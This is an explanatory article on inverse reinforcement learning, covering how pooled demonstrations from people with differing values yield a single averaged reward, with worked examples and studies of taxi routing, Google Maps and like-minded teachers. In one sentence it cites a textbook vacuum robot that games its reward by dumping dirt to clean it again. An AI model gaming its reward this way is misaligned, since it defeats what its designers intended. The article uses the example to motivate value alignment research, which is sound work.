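# From one demonstrator's reward to many people's conflicting values in inverse reinforcement learning

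## How inverse reinforcement learning reads a reward from one demonstrator

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each situation, higher for better, and the methods assume that whoever produced the behaviour was seeking a high total. Ordinary reinforcement learning works the other way round, with an engineer writing the reward function and an algorithm searching for behaviour that gets a high total. Much of the early work on IRL, from about 2000, concerned robots that had to learn a task by watching someone perform it. In the mid-2010s, AI safety researchers took up IRL as a way for machines to learn what people value. But people want different things and the standard methods return a single reward function, a problem that the robotics work could mostly ignore.

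### A world of six squares

IRL usually describes the world as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each next state when an agent takes a given action in a given state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

In a simple example, a robot moves on a grid of two rows and three columns. It starts at the bottom left, its goal is at the bottom right, and a puddle fills the square between them. The top row is dry. The six squares are the states, and the actions are moves up, down, left and right. Every move succeeds, and a run ends when the robot reaches the goal.

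A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. An MDP compares policies by their discounted return, which is the sum of the rewards along the way, each multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 once for every earlier move. With γ = 0.9, a reward counts in full at the start, at 0.9 of its size after one move, and at 0.81 after two.

Most of the early IRL papers also assume that the reward is linear. Each state s has a short list of features φ(s), here whether the square is dry, whether it is a puddle and whether it is the goal, and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

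R(s) = w · φ(s)

Only the weights w are unknown. Two routes matter in the example, and the discounted amount of each feature along each route is easy to calculate.

| Route | Moves | Dry ground | Puddle | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the puddle | 2 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Around it | 4 | 3.44 | 0 | 0.66 |

A route's return is its row multiplied by the weights. If the demonstrator, the person whose behaviour the robot observes, has weights of 0 for dry ground, −5 for the puddle and 10 for the goal, wading has a return of 3.6 and the detour has a return of 6.56, so the demonstrator goes around. With a puddle weight of −1, wading would have a return of 7.2, and the same person would walk through the puddle.

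### Many rewards fit the same walk

In inverse reinforcement learning, the robot doesn't know the weights. It sees someone take the detour and has to infer what that person wanted. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed the problem as extracting the reward of an MDP, given the rest of the MDP and optimal behaviour in it. They named degeneracy as a key issue, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same policy optimal.

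In the grid example, many different rewards explain the same walk. With the goal weight at 10 and the dry weight at 0, any puddle weight below about −1.71 makes the detour the best route, so −5 and −500 both fit. Doubling all the weights also leaves the best route unchanged, and this freedom of scale causes trouble when adding up different people's rewards. If every weight is zero, all routes are equally good, so the walk is also consistent with a person who cares about nothing.

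It would be harmless for many rewards to explain the same walk if the robot only had to repeat that walk, but a reward is usually learned so that it can be used somewhere new. Puddle weights of −5 and −500 both fit the observed walk, but on a map where the detour took ten moves, a robot with a weight of −5 would walk through the puddle and a robot with −500 would still go around.

Ng and Russell proved an exact condition for which rewards fit, which Jordan Alexander restates in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. Label the actions so that a₁ is whatever the demonstrator does in each state, and write P with a subscript for the matrix of transition probabilities under an action. The value V of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of what follows, V = R + γP_{a₁}V, which rearranges to V = (I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹R. The demonstrator's choice is optimal exactly when it leads to at least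 as much value as any alternative a would, from every state. Substituting for V gives

(P_{a₁} − P_a)(I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

These are linear inequalities in R, and R = 0 satisfies all of them. To choose among the other solutions, Ng and Russell favoured rewards that make the demonstrator's action much better than the next-best action, and small rewards that are zero in most states. Linear programming then finds the answer quickly. But the researchers chose these preferences themselves, and nothing in the observed behaviour shows that the demonstrator's real reward is simple or that the second-best action was much worse. In their later Bayesian version of IRL, Ramachandran and Amir used prior knowledge and the demonstrator's actions to compute a probability distribution over reward functions instead of choosing one.

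### Matching what the demonstrator's policy produces

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked around the ambiguity by looking for a policy that scores about as well as the demonstrator's on the true reward, without having to identify that reward.

Their tool is the vector of feature expectations, μ(π): the average discounted amount of each feature that a policy π produces. The rows of the table above are feature expectations for two policies. Because the reward is linear, a policy's expected return is just w · μ(π). Suppose the learner finds a policy whose feature expectations lie within a small distance ε of the demonstrator's, μ_E. Then

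|w · μ(π) − w · μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

as long as the weight vector has length at most 1, which rescaling can always arrange. The bound holds for every such w, so the learner never needs to know which one is real.

The algorithm that finds the policy starts from an arbitrary one. It then computes the reward weights under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin. If that margin is below ε, it stops. Otherwise, it computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats the process with new weights.

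The procedure needs two rounds on the six squares if wading is the arbitrary first policy. The demonstrator's route has much more dry ground than wading does and no puddle, so the first guess at the weights is roughly 0.94 for dry ground, −0.35 for the puddle and −0.06 for the goal. The best policy under those weights is to pace up and down on the dry squares for ever. That policy collects 10 units of dry ground, while the demonstrator collected 3.44, so the second guess has to make dry ground slightly unattractive. The new weights are about −0.09, −0.99 and 0.11, and the best policy under them is the detour, which matches the demonstrator exactly. But these weights make the puddle count nine times as heavily as the goal, when for the demonstrator it counted half as heavily. Abbeel and Ng state explicitly that their guarantee covers performance and that the algorithm may never recover the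 underlying reward.

When no single policy in the collection matches the demonstrator, the learner can mix several by picking one at random, with weighted probabilities, at the start of each run. Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds grows only a little faster than the number of features. In their tests on a 128-by-128 grid world, the learner came close to the demonstrator's score with far fewer demonstrations than methods that copied actions directly.

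Their other experiment used a driving simulator. One of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, on a highway where the car always went faster than the traffic around it. "Nice" driving put avoiding collisions first, while "nasty" driving meant hitting as many cars as possible. The algorithm ran separately on each recording, producing a set of reward weights and a controller that imitated the style. The researchers judged the imitation qualitatively because they had no true reward to score it against. The weight on collisions was −0.077 for the nice driver and +0.234 for the nasty one.

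### Demonstrators who are only mostly consistent

People do not take the best route every time, and a method that assumes they do can find no reward worth having when a demonstration contains a mistake. The usual repair is to call the demonstrator Boltzmann-rational: better options are more likely, but no option is impossible. For whole routes the model says

P(route) ∝ exp(β × return of the route)

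where β sets how consistent the demonstrator is. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best route takes all the probability. If wading and the detour were the only two options, with returns of 3.6 and 6.56, a demonstrator with β = 1 would take the detour about 95% of the time.

Inference uses the formula in reverse, working from observed choices to reward weights. Suppose the demonstrator takes the detour on eight trips out of ten. The most likely weights are those that give the detour a probability of 0.8, which at β = 1 requires its return to be ln 4, or about 1.39, higher than the return from wading. With the goal at 10 and dry ground at 0, the puddle weight must be −3.25. The all-zero reward is now a poor explanation because it makes the two routes equally likely, so the ten trips are only about a seventh as probable as under the fitted weights. The model thus deals with the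 worst of the degeneracy by assuming a particular pattern of error, and the inferred weight depends on that assumption. At β = 0.5, the same ten trips give a puddle weight of about −4.8.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reached the exponential formula from another side (with β set to 1 and no discount along the path). Many probability distributions over paths reproduce a demonstrator's average feature counts. They chose the one with the highest entropy, the one that commits itself to nothing beyond those averages, and it has exactly this form. The slope of the log-likelihood then turns out to be simple:

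observed feature counts − feature counts the model expects

At the best-fitting weights, the slope of the likelihood is zero and the model's predicted feature averages equal the demonstrator's. In the small example, the demonstrator waded on two trips in ten, an average of 0.18 units of puddle per trip, and the fitted model also predicts 0.18. The maximum likelihood solution therefore satisfies Abbeel and Ng's matching condition, so their performance guarantee applies.

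In *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011) used a closely related method that applies the exponential to single actions instead of whole routes. Their version, maximum-likelihood IRL, starts from a guess at the weights, computes the long-run value of each action, and converts those values into action probabilities with β = 0.5. It then repeatedly adjusts the weights by gradient ascent to make the observed actions as probable as possible. They gave it a single path across a five-by-five grid with puddles. The path was one of many shortest routes to the goal, so the demonstrator might have missed the puddles by luck. The fitted reward still ranked puddles below dry ground, because a walker who dislikes puddles is more likely to take that path than one who does not mind them.

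The two versions can give the same path different probabilities. Ziebart and colleagues gave an example with three equally good paths, two of which share their first step. Their model gives each path a probability of one third. A model that works action by action splits the probability evenly at the first junction, so the path that branches off alone gets half and the other two get a quarter each. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes maximum causal entropy IRL, a refinement of the entropy approach for environments with chance events, as the most popular formulation of the problem.

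### Where the single reward enters

Given a set of recorded trajectories ζ₁, ζ₂ and so on, maximum-likelihood and maximum-entropy IRL both look for the weights that maximise

L(w) = Σᵢ log P(ζᵢ | w)

The formula indexes the trajectories but not the weights, so one vector w has to account for every trajectory. Abbeel and Ng's method combines the trajectories one step earlier, by averaging their feature counts into a single μ_E. Neither formula has a variable for who produced each trajectory.

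Strictly, the assumption is that all the demonstrations follow one reward, whether they come from one person or several. A crew whose members all want the same thing therefore satisfies it. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues pointed out that a single driver can violate it by driving safely to the store one day and rushing to a meeting the next. They also noted that much of the earlier work on learning from several experts assumed that the experts shared a reward and differed only in reliability.

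Ziebart and colleagues relied on this assumption to model many drivers at once. They collected twelve weeks of GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles, and modelled the road network as an MDP with over 300,000 states. They let destinations differ between trips but used one set of weights on 22 road features for all the drivers, and called the result the drivers' "collective utility function". On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the model's predicted routes overlapped with the real ones for 79% of the distance, compared with 72% for a model that assumes drivers take the fastest route. That is a real gain in predicting taxi routes, but it does not establish that any of the 25 drivers had those weights.

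It was sensible to assume a single reward for a robot copying a driver or a pilot, because the engineer picks a demonstrator who already does the job in the way the engineer wants. An engineer who preferred the nice style of driving to the nasty one could give the algorithm the nice recording. Helicopter flight was another of the field's best-known applications, and Ge's lecture slides, *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list it with four-legged walking. A helicopter learner that explored at random would very probably crash on its first flight, and a skilled pilot's demonstration gives it a safe place to start. The features in such work describe lanes, distances and collisions, so the inferred reward can't reflect anything else the demonstrator cares about. If two pilots fly differently, the engineer chooses one of them, and so decides whose reward counts before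 the inference starts.

### From copying a task to learning human values

The ambition to learn about people, and not only from them, dates back to Russell (1998), who introduced IRL in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*. Arora and Doshi note in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that he suggested IRL could supply computational models of human and animal behaviour, which are hard to write by hand. Abbeel and Ng wrote in a footnote that the "true" reward a driver maximises is perhaps personal happiness, and that the practical difficulty is expressing this as a function of the states in a driving problem. Their list of features let them set this difficulty aside.

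By the mid-2010s, researchers concerned with the long-run safety of AI were writing about the value alignment problem, the problem of giving a machine objectives that agree with those of the people it affects. Norbert Wiener had already warned in 1960 that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook gives the example of a vacuum robot that is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, so it dumps the dirt out and cleans it up again. If engineers cannot write down the objective correctly, having the machine infer it from what people do seems like a solution.

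Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argued in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that plain IRL has two flaws. First, a robot that copied its owner's reward would try to get coffee for itself in the morning, when its goal should be for the owner to have coffee. This is easy to fix. Second, IRL treats the person as an expert acting alone, but acting efficiently is often a poor way to teach.

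"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" recasts the problem as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same payoff, which is set by the human's reward function and its parameter θ. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability distribution over its possible values. In the joint strategy that maximises the human's reward, the human may teach and the robot may deliberately learn.

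Their office-supplies example shows why the human benefits from teaching the robot. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human first makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot starts out treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A human working in isolation makes two paperclips, which are worth slightly more than staples. A robot expecting that kind of expert learns only that θ is above one half, so its average estimate is 0.75 and it makes 90 paperclips. These are worth 46.8 to the human, while 50 of each would have been worth 50. If the human instead makes one paperclip and one staple, they lose 0.04 on the first move but gain 3.2 on the second, provided the robot takes this as a sign that they value the two almost equally.

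Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best joint strategy reduces to a planning problem for a single agent, in which all the robot needs to track about the past is its current probability distribution over θ. There is only one θ because the game has only one human. They mentioned a robot serving several people with competing objectives as an interesting extension but did not pursue it. Other researchers have since studied versions with several humans. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell listed how a machine should decide when its actions affect more than one person among the open problems of the approach, which he now calls assistance games. The first of his three principles for such machines, that their only objective should be to realise human preferences, does not specify which humans.

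A principal is a person on whose behalf a machine acts. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) used the term "single principal" for the problem of aligning a machine with one human or with "a team of humans in close agreement with one another". They classed both IRL and its cooperative version as work on this problem, and judged that the two had only begun to address even this narrower problem.

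## What a single reward fitted to pooled demonstrations represents

Pooling treats demonstrations from several people as if one person had produced them all, and it remains common. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), which deals with demonstrators of unequal skill, notes that most imitation-learning algorithms assume one optimal policy generated every demonstration. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) calls the similar assumption of a single type of expert problematic because real-world data usually come from a mixed population. An IRL algorithm still returns a reward function for such data, but that reward describes an imaginary person whose average behaviour equals the group's and who need not resemble anyone in it.

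### The fit matches the group's average

Suppose that N people each cross the same MDP once, from the same starting point. Write f(ζ) for the feature totals along a trajectory ζ, so that its return is w · f(ζ). With β set to 1, the maximum-entropy model is

P(ζ | w) = exp(w · f(ζ)) / Z(w)

where Z(w) is the sum of exp(w · f(ζ)) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, applied this model to N demonstrators who each have a private reward function. Taking logarithms and adding up the demonstrations gives the pooled log-likelihood:

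L(w) = w · Σᵢ f(ζᵢ) − N log Z(w)

The slope of the first term is the sum of the observed feature totals. In the second term, differentiating Z(w) multiplies each exponential by its own f(ζ), and dividing by Z(w) turns the exponentials back into probabilities. The slope of log Z(w) is therefore the average feature totals that the model predicts, written E_w[f]. Setting the slope of L to zero gives

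Σᵢ f(ζᵢ) − N E_w[f] = 0, and so E_w[f] = (1/N) Σᵢ f(ζᵢ)

L is concave, so this point is its maximum. At the best fit, then, the policy's feature expectations equal the average over the demonstrators.

L depends on the demonstrations only through that average, so two groups with the same average have the same fitted reward, however much their members differ. People who supply more trajectories also have more influence, so a driver with 200 recorded trips counts twice as much as a driver with 100.

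A neural network can represent a more complicated reward than a weighted sum of features can, but all the demonstrators still share that reward. Gleave and Toyer derive the same matching condition for discounted rewards and for environments with chance events. They also show that a neural network leaves no fixed features to match, but the training gradient is still the difference between an average over all the demonstrations and an average over the model's own behaviour.

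With one demonstrator, matching feature expectations guaranteed that the learner's policy scored as well as the demonstrator's, whatever the true weights were. The guarantee is weaker for a group. By the standards of a member whose true weights are wₖ, the fitted policy is worth

wₖ · E_w[f] = (1/N) Σᵢ wₖ · f(ζᵢ)

A policy trained on a single reward fitted to a group's pooled driving demonstrations gives each person what they would get, on average, by letting a randomly chosen member of the group drive. That is as good as the group's average driving if everyone wants the same thing, but it may be far worse than driving themselves if people want different things.

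Unlike the feature expectations, the fitted weights are generally not averages. In the puddle world of six squares, with the goal weight at 10 and the dry weight at 0, suppose two people make equally many trips. One has a puddle weight of −1.71, which makes the two routes equally good, so they take the detour half the time. The other has a puddle weight of −6 and takes the detour 98% of the time. Together they take it on 74% of trips, which a single puddle weight of about −2.9 reproduces. Neither person has that weight, and the mean of their two weights is about −3.9. The fitted weight differs from the mean because behaviour levels off as preferences get stronger. Someone who already takes the detour on nearly every trip can hardly take it more often, however much they hate the puddle.

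### A hundred drivers and one obstacle

Suppose that 100 drivers meet an obstacle in the middle of a road. Sixty pass it on the left, at position −1, and forty on the right, at position +1. Nobody hits it, at position 0. The engineer gives the algorithm only one feature, the position, and its average is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × (+1) = −0.2. With a weight w on position, the model's probabilities for left, obstacle and right are proportional to e^(−w), 1 and e^w. The fitted weight must therefore satisfy

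(e^w − e^(−w)) / (e^(−w) + 1 + e^w) = −0.2

The solution is a weight of about −0.305, which puts 44% of drivers on the left, 32% in the obstacle and 24% on the right. The average position is −0.2, as it has to be, but the model predicts that about a third of drivers will crash when none of them did. The weight also doesn't describe any individual driver, since a weight far below zero best explains someone who always passes on the left, and one far above zero best explains someone who always passes on the right.

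The crashes come from the choice of features. Suppose the engineer adds an "obstacle" feature that equals 1 at position 0 and 0 elsewhere. Its observed average is zero, so its fitted weight falls without limit unless the engineer sets one. (*Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Wu and Lv, 2020) fixed the collision weight at −10 in a model of real highway drivers because this gave better accuracy than learning it.) With crashes ruled out, the ratio of left to right is e^(−2w) = 60/40, so the position weight w is about −0.203. The model now reproduces the observed behaviour.

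The fitted reward is 0.203 for passing on the left and −0.203 for passing on the right, so a policy that maximises it always passes on the left.

| Position | Observed | Fit with position only | Fit with obstacle feature added | Maximising the second fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left (−1) | 60% | 44% | 60% | 100% |
| Obstacle (0) | 0% | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| Right (+1) | 40% | 24% | 40% | 0% |

This example involves two separate losses. The crashes come from a fault in the model of behaviour, and adding one feature fixes them. The minority's choice disappears even when the model of behaviour is perfect, because a machine that maximises the reward always takes the side with the higher reward. More features describing the road would not bring that choice back. The engineer would need a feature describing the driver, or a separate reward for each group. Even with 51 drivers on the left and 49 on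 the right, the maximising policy goes left every time.

Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) studied much the same problem in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, using a racing driver who sometimes steers left of an obstacle and sometimes right. They looked at behaviour cloning, which copies actions without inferring a reward. When the policy was a bell curve of fixed width, the best-fitting curve lay between the two sides and the car drove into the obstacle. They attributed this to the measure of fit, which heavily penalises a policy for leaving out something the demonstrator did but has no explicit penalty for adding something the demonstrator never did. When they reversed the measure, the policy consistently steered to one side.

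Ke and colleagues counted this as a success, arguing that imitating any one good solution is enough in many tasks. That is reasonable if the driver doesn't mind which side the car takes. But if different people chose the two sides, the same method gives one group what it wants but not the other.

### Sampling from the policy and maximising the reward

A machine can use a fitted model either by sampling, taking each trajectory with the probability the model assigns it, or by maximising, taking the highest-reward trajectory every time. The matching result applies only to sampling. In the obstacle example, a machine that samples has an average position of −0.2, the same as the drivers, while one that maximises has an average position of −1.

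Sampling preserves the share of outcomes that the minority prefers, but those outcomes don't always go to the minority. Suppose the 100 drivers become passengers in a self-driving car, and each wants the side they used to choose. With sampling, the car goes left on 60% of trips, whoever is in it, so on average 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of passengers get the side they want. Maximising satisfies 60% of passengers, but the forty who prefer the right never get it. A car with a separate reward for each passenger could satisfy everyone.

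With a single demonstrator, it makes sense to maximise the fitted reward because the entropy approach treats suboptimal actions as random mistakes, as Gleave and Toyer explain, and a machine usually shouldn't copy mistakes. Applied to the pooled drivers, the same reasoning implies that forty people wanted to go left and made a mistake. This is sometimes correct, and there is a proof that pooling works when demonstrators want the same thing and differ only by noise. But the pooled data would look the same if all forty had chosen deliberately.

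### What pooling discards

Because the fit depends only on average features, different groups with the same average show what information is missing.

Pooling demonstrations discards information about who wanted what. Sixty drivers who always pass on the left and forty who always pass on the right have the same average as 100 drivers who each pass on the left 60% of the time. The drivers with fixed habits would want a car that passes on the side they prefer, while the others might not care. Opposite tastes can also cancel out. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, asked 21 students about their driving preferences. Nine disliked exploring unfamiliar areas, eight liked it and four didn't care. If their driving matched their answers, a pooled weight on unfamiliar roads would be close to zero, which is right only for the four who didn't care.

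A group may also have found several distinct good solutions, and an average of good solutions can be a bad one. The same can happen with a single demonstrator that varies its route. *Offline Diversity Maximization Under Imitation Constraints* (2023) describes a simulated four-legged robot that has to reach a target behind a box. The demonstrator could climb over the box or go around either side. One algorithm trained a single policy to match how often the demonstrator visited each place, and that robot got stuck in front of the box more often as the box got taller. Another method learned several separate skills from the demonstrations, and one of them reliably went around the left side.

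Maximising the fitted reward discards minority aims, including important ones. Suppose 95 of 100 people enter a building by the steps and five, who use wheelchairs, take the ramp. A model with a feature for each entrance reproduces these shares exactly. Its reward for the steps is ln 19, or about 2.9, higher than its reward for the ramp, so a robot guide that maximises this reward leads everyone to the steps. An engineer could prevent this by recording who uses a wheelchair, but would first have to realise that this information matters.

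The pooled reward also mostly loses the strength of people's preferences. If the sixty drivers pass on the left to save a second, and the forty pass on the right because a low branch on the left would damage their vans, the fitted reward still favours the left. In the puddle example, if the person with a puddle weight of −6 had a weight of −60 instead, they would take the detour every time instead of 98% of the time, and the pooled weight would move only from −2.87 to −2.93. Separate fits would not measure that dislike precisely either, but they would show that one person almost always avoids the puddle and the other is indifferent.

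Averages also don't show which features occur together in one person's behavior. To illustrate feature matching, Ziebart and colleagues describe a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month, and the model has to match both totals. For a group, such totals don't show whether the same people drive on the interstate and cross the bridges. In one town, half the drivers might take a route with both a highway and a bridge, while the rest take a route with neither. In another, half might take a route with only a highway and half a route with only a bridge. Both towns average 0.5 on each feature. If all four kinds of route are available, the fitted weights are zero for both towns, and the model predicts that a quarter of drivers take each route.

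A feature for "highway and bridge together" would distinguish the towns. But no feature of a single trip can show whether the same people take the highway in the morning and the bridge at night. The algorithm would need data linking each person's trips.

### Why one reward can still serve many drivers

Ziebart and colleagues, who studied taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, knew that drivers differ. In their survey, 21 students chose among seven routes between two familiar places under six conditions, such as rush hour or fresh snow, and no route got more than eight votes under any condition. They note that their method can learn separate weights for each driver or one set for a group, and they chose a single set for the 25 taxi drivers.

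The model accounted for some of the variation with context. The weight on a type of road could change with the time of day and the day of the week, and the model included reports of accidents, congestion and closures. Adding this context raised the share of turns predicted correctly from 91.0% to 93.2%. Given a start and a destination, the predicted route overlapped with the real one for 82.6% of the distance, ten percentage points more than with the fastest-route model. The model treated any remaining differences among the drivers as randomness.

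This was a sensible choice because the researchers wanted to recommend routes that an efficient taxi driver would take. All the drivers had lived in the area for at least 15 years and had driven taxis there for almost 13 on average. The researchers had picked people whose judgement they wanted to copy, as an engineer picks a skilled helicopter pilot. An ordinary motorist using the recommendations would get routes based on the combined habits of professionals, who may care more about time and less about stress than the motorist does.

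Google has applied IRL on a far larger scale. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a road network with about 200 million states and a training set of 110 million trips, recorded while people used the app's navigation. The trips carry no user identities. Google's researchers trained a separate reward for each geographic region and vehicle type (cars or two-wheelers such as mopeds), so everyone in a region with the same kind of vehicle shares one reward. Rewards trained in one region predicted routes less well in others, so some of the differences among drivers come from where they drive. The researchers mention personal rewards as a possible next step.

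*World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) reports as its main result a 16–24% improvement in route quality, measured as the relative increase in the share of trips that exactly match the suggested route. For cars worldwide, that share rose from 42.8% to 49.6%. The 24% figure is for two-wheelers, for which the researchers had no worldwide data.

About half of the car trips still differed from the suggested route, but not necessarily because those drivers had different tastes. The model used fixed travel times estimated from past traffic, so a driver who went around an unexpected jam would also count as a mismatch. The system recommends the route with the highest reward rather than sampling one, so two people making the same journey in the same kind of vehicle get the same recommendation, even if one of them hates narrow lanes.

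One reward works well here partly because much of the information in the trips is useful to everyone. In Nottingham, Google's map data marked a road as private because of a gate, so the app sent drivers on a long detour. The gate is almost never closed and people regularly drove through, so the algorithm learned a large positive reward for that stretch of road and the app began to recommend it. This corrected the map without requiring a compromise between people who wanted different things.

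Both studies also take each trip's destination as given, so the pooled reward leaves out the biggest difference among drivers, which is where they want to go. It averages only how they weigh time against things like turns, distance and types of road, and they largely agree on some of this. None of the 21 students liked being stuck behind a slow driver, and none disliked highways.

Huang and colleagues compared how accurately individual rewards and a shared reward predict driving, using recordings of traffic on US Highway 101. For each of 100 drivers, they learned a reward from 35 five-second clips and tested it on 15 others. They also fitted one shared reward to 150 clips from 20 vehicles and tested it on the same 100 drivers. They measured error as the distance between the driver's actual position after five seconds and the closest of the model's three most likely predictions. The error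 averaged 2.07 metres with individual rewards and 2.68 metres with the shared one. Since the shared reward came from only 20 vehicles, some of that gap may reflect the small sample rather than pooling.

A standard traffic model had an error of 4.50 metres, although it made only one prediction where the others made three. The general reward thus captured much of how people drive. Most drivers cared about keeping a safe distance from the vehicles in front and behind, while their weights on speed, comfort and inconvenience to others varied more. The general reward was also less sensitive to errors in predicting the surrounding traffic. When the researchers replaced the recorded movements of other cars with forecasts, the error rose less with the general reward (to 2.72 metres) than with individual rewards (to 2.32 metres).

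In navigation, a reward that fits a driver poorly usually does little harm because the driver can ignore the suggested route. If Google learned personal rewards, it could suggest different routes to different people without making anyone much worse off. But personal rewards would not solve the problem for a decision that everyone has to share, such as where to build a new road.

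## When demonstrators' differences can be treated as noise

A pooled reward may describe nobody in the group, but this matters less if everyone wants the same thing and their behaviour differs only through error. Researchers have made that assumption precise in two ways. In the first, each person i has their own reward weights, equal to a shared vector plus noise:

wᵢ = w* + ηᵢ

Here w* is the true weight vector, and ηᵢ is person i's random deviation from it, drawn independently from the same distribution for everyone. Each person behaves optimally under their own weights. In the second version, everyone has the weights w* and people differ only in skill, for example by having different Boltzmann parameters β.

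Both versions treat w* as the standard of success. The learner wants a policy that scores well on w*, even if some demonstrators would dislike it by their own weights. When people really disagree, no such standard exists. Suppose that of the 100 drivers who met an obstacle, the 60 who passed on the left have a weight of −1 on position and the 40 who passed on the right have a weight of +1. The average is −0.2, so every driver's weight equals −0.2 plus a deviation of −0.8 or +1.2. Any group's weights can be split this way, whatever its members want. Treating the deviations as noise requires the further assumption that all the drivers were really aiming for −0.2 and deviated from it by mistake.

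### How well pooling works for like-minded people

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers* (Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia, 2021) compares ordinary IRL's performance under the first version with that of a "uniform mixture", a policy that picks one demonstrator at random at the start of each run and behaves as that person would throughout. Apprenticeship learning and maximum-entropy IRL both match the demonstrators' average features, so the policies they learn should score about as well as the mixture.

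The remaining error comes from having a limited sample. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the learner's return on w* is within ε of the mixture's, with probability at least 1 − δ, if each trajectory is long enough and the number of demonstrators n satisfies

n ≥ 72 d ln(2/δ) / (ε²(1 − γ)²)

where d is the number of features, each feature lies between −1 and 1, and w* has length at most 1. With three features, a discount factor of 0.9 and 95% confidence, getting within 1 of the mixture takes almost 80,000 people, each observed for 38 steps. (No return can exceed about 17 on this scale.) The bound is very cautious, and in the researchers' simulations 50 trajectories were enough to make the two returns nearly identical.

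So far nothing depends on the demonstrators being like-minded. That assumption is needed to show that the mixture itself is any good. Let π* be the best policy under the true weights and πᵢ the policy of person i. By that person's own weights, πᵢ is at least as good as π*. Since w* = wᵢ − ηᵢ, it follows that

w* · μ(π*) − w* · μ(πᵢ) ≤ ηᵢ · (μ(πᵢ) − μ(π*))

A person's noise therefore limits how far their behaviour can fall short of the best. If the noise on each feature has mean zero and standard deviation σ, the average length of ηᵢ is at most σ√d. The difference between the two feature expectations has length at most 2√d/(1 − γ). The mixture's expected shortfall is at most the product of these bounds, 2dσ/(1 − γ), which grows in proportion to both σ and the number of features. Adding more people does not reduce this bound, because a larger sample only gives a more accurate estimate of the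 same imperfect mixture.

In the full version of the paper, Noothigattu and colleagues use an example to show why the number of features matters. One option has a valuable feature, and the others cover every possible combination of worthless features. Noise makes each person like roughly half of the worthless features, and one option has exactly the ones that person likes. With enough features, that option looks better to them than the valuable one, and many people therefore choose a worthless option.

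They also simulated a walker who crosses a ten-by-ten room to fetch milk, soothing crying babies on the way and trying not to disturb the others. The mixture's average return fell from 3.93 to 0.39 when the standard deviation of the noise rose from 0.5 to 1, which is as large as the largest true weight. In a sailing task with ten features, the return fell from 14.27 to 9.84. So people's values have to be quite similar for their average behaviour to be close to the best.

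### Three options that each attract a third of people

Noothigattu and colleagues argued that in the worst case no algorithm can do better than the average demonstrator, even with unlimited data. Their construction, shown here with round numbers, has three options and six features.

| Option | Features 1 and 2 | Features 3 and 4 | Features 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | −1, 2 | 2, −1 |
| B | 2, −1 | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
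| C | −1, 2 | 2, −1 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the true weights are 1 on features 1 and 2 and 0 on the rest. Option A is then worth 2, while B and C are each worth 1. But a person with noisy weights w₁ and w₂ on the first two features chooses A only if both are positive and neither is more than twice the other. If the noise on those two weights is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, only about 35% of people choose A, and a small change to the −1s makes that share exactly a third. B and C mirror each other, so each also gets a third.

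If the true weights are instead on features 3 and 4, B is the best option, and if they are on features 5 and 6, C is. People still split evenly in both cases, so the data look the same whichever option is best. An algorithm has to give at least one option a probability of a third or less. If that option is the best one, the algorithm's expected return is at most 4/3, which is what it would get by copying a randomly chosen demonstrator.

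This proof has a gap, however. The theorem assumes independent noise on every feature, but the argument leaves out the noise on the four features whose true weight is zero. If Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 affects all six weights, about 41% of people choose the best option and about 29% choose each of the others, so a large enough sample reveals which is best. The construction therefore establishes the limit only for people who misjudge the relevant features but ignore the irrelevant ones.

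Noothigattu and colleagues showed how to find the best option in problems with a single choice, provided that option can be identified. Their method assumes Gaussian noise of known size and searches for the true weights that would produce the observed share of people choosing each option. In simulations with 500 people, it could find the best option even when almost nobody had chosen it.

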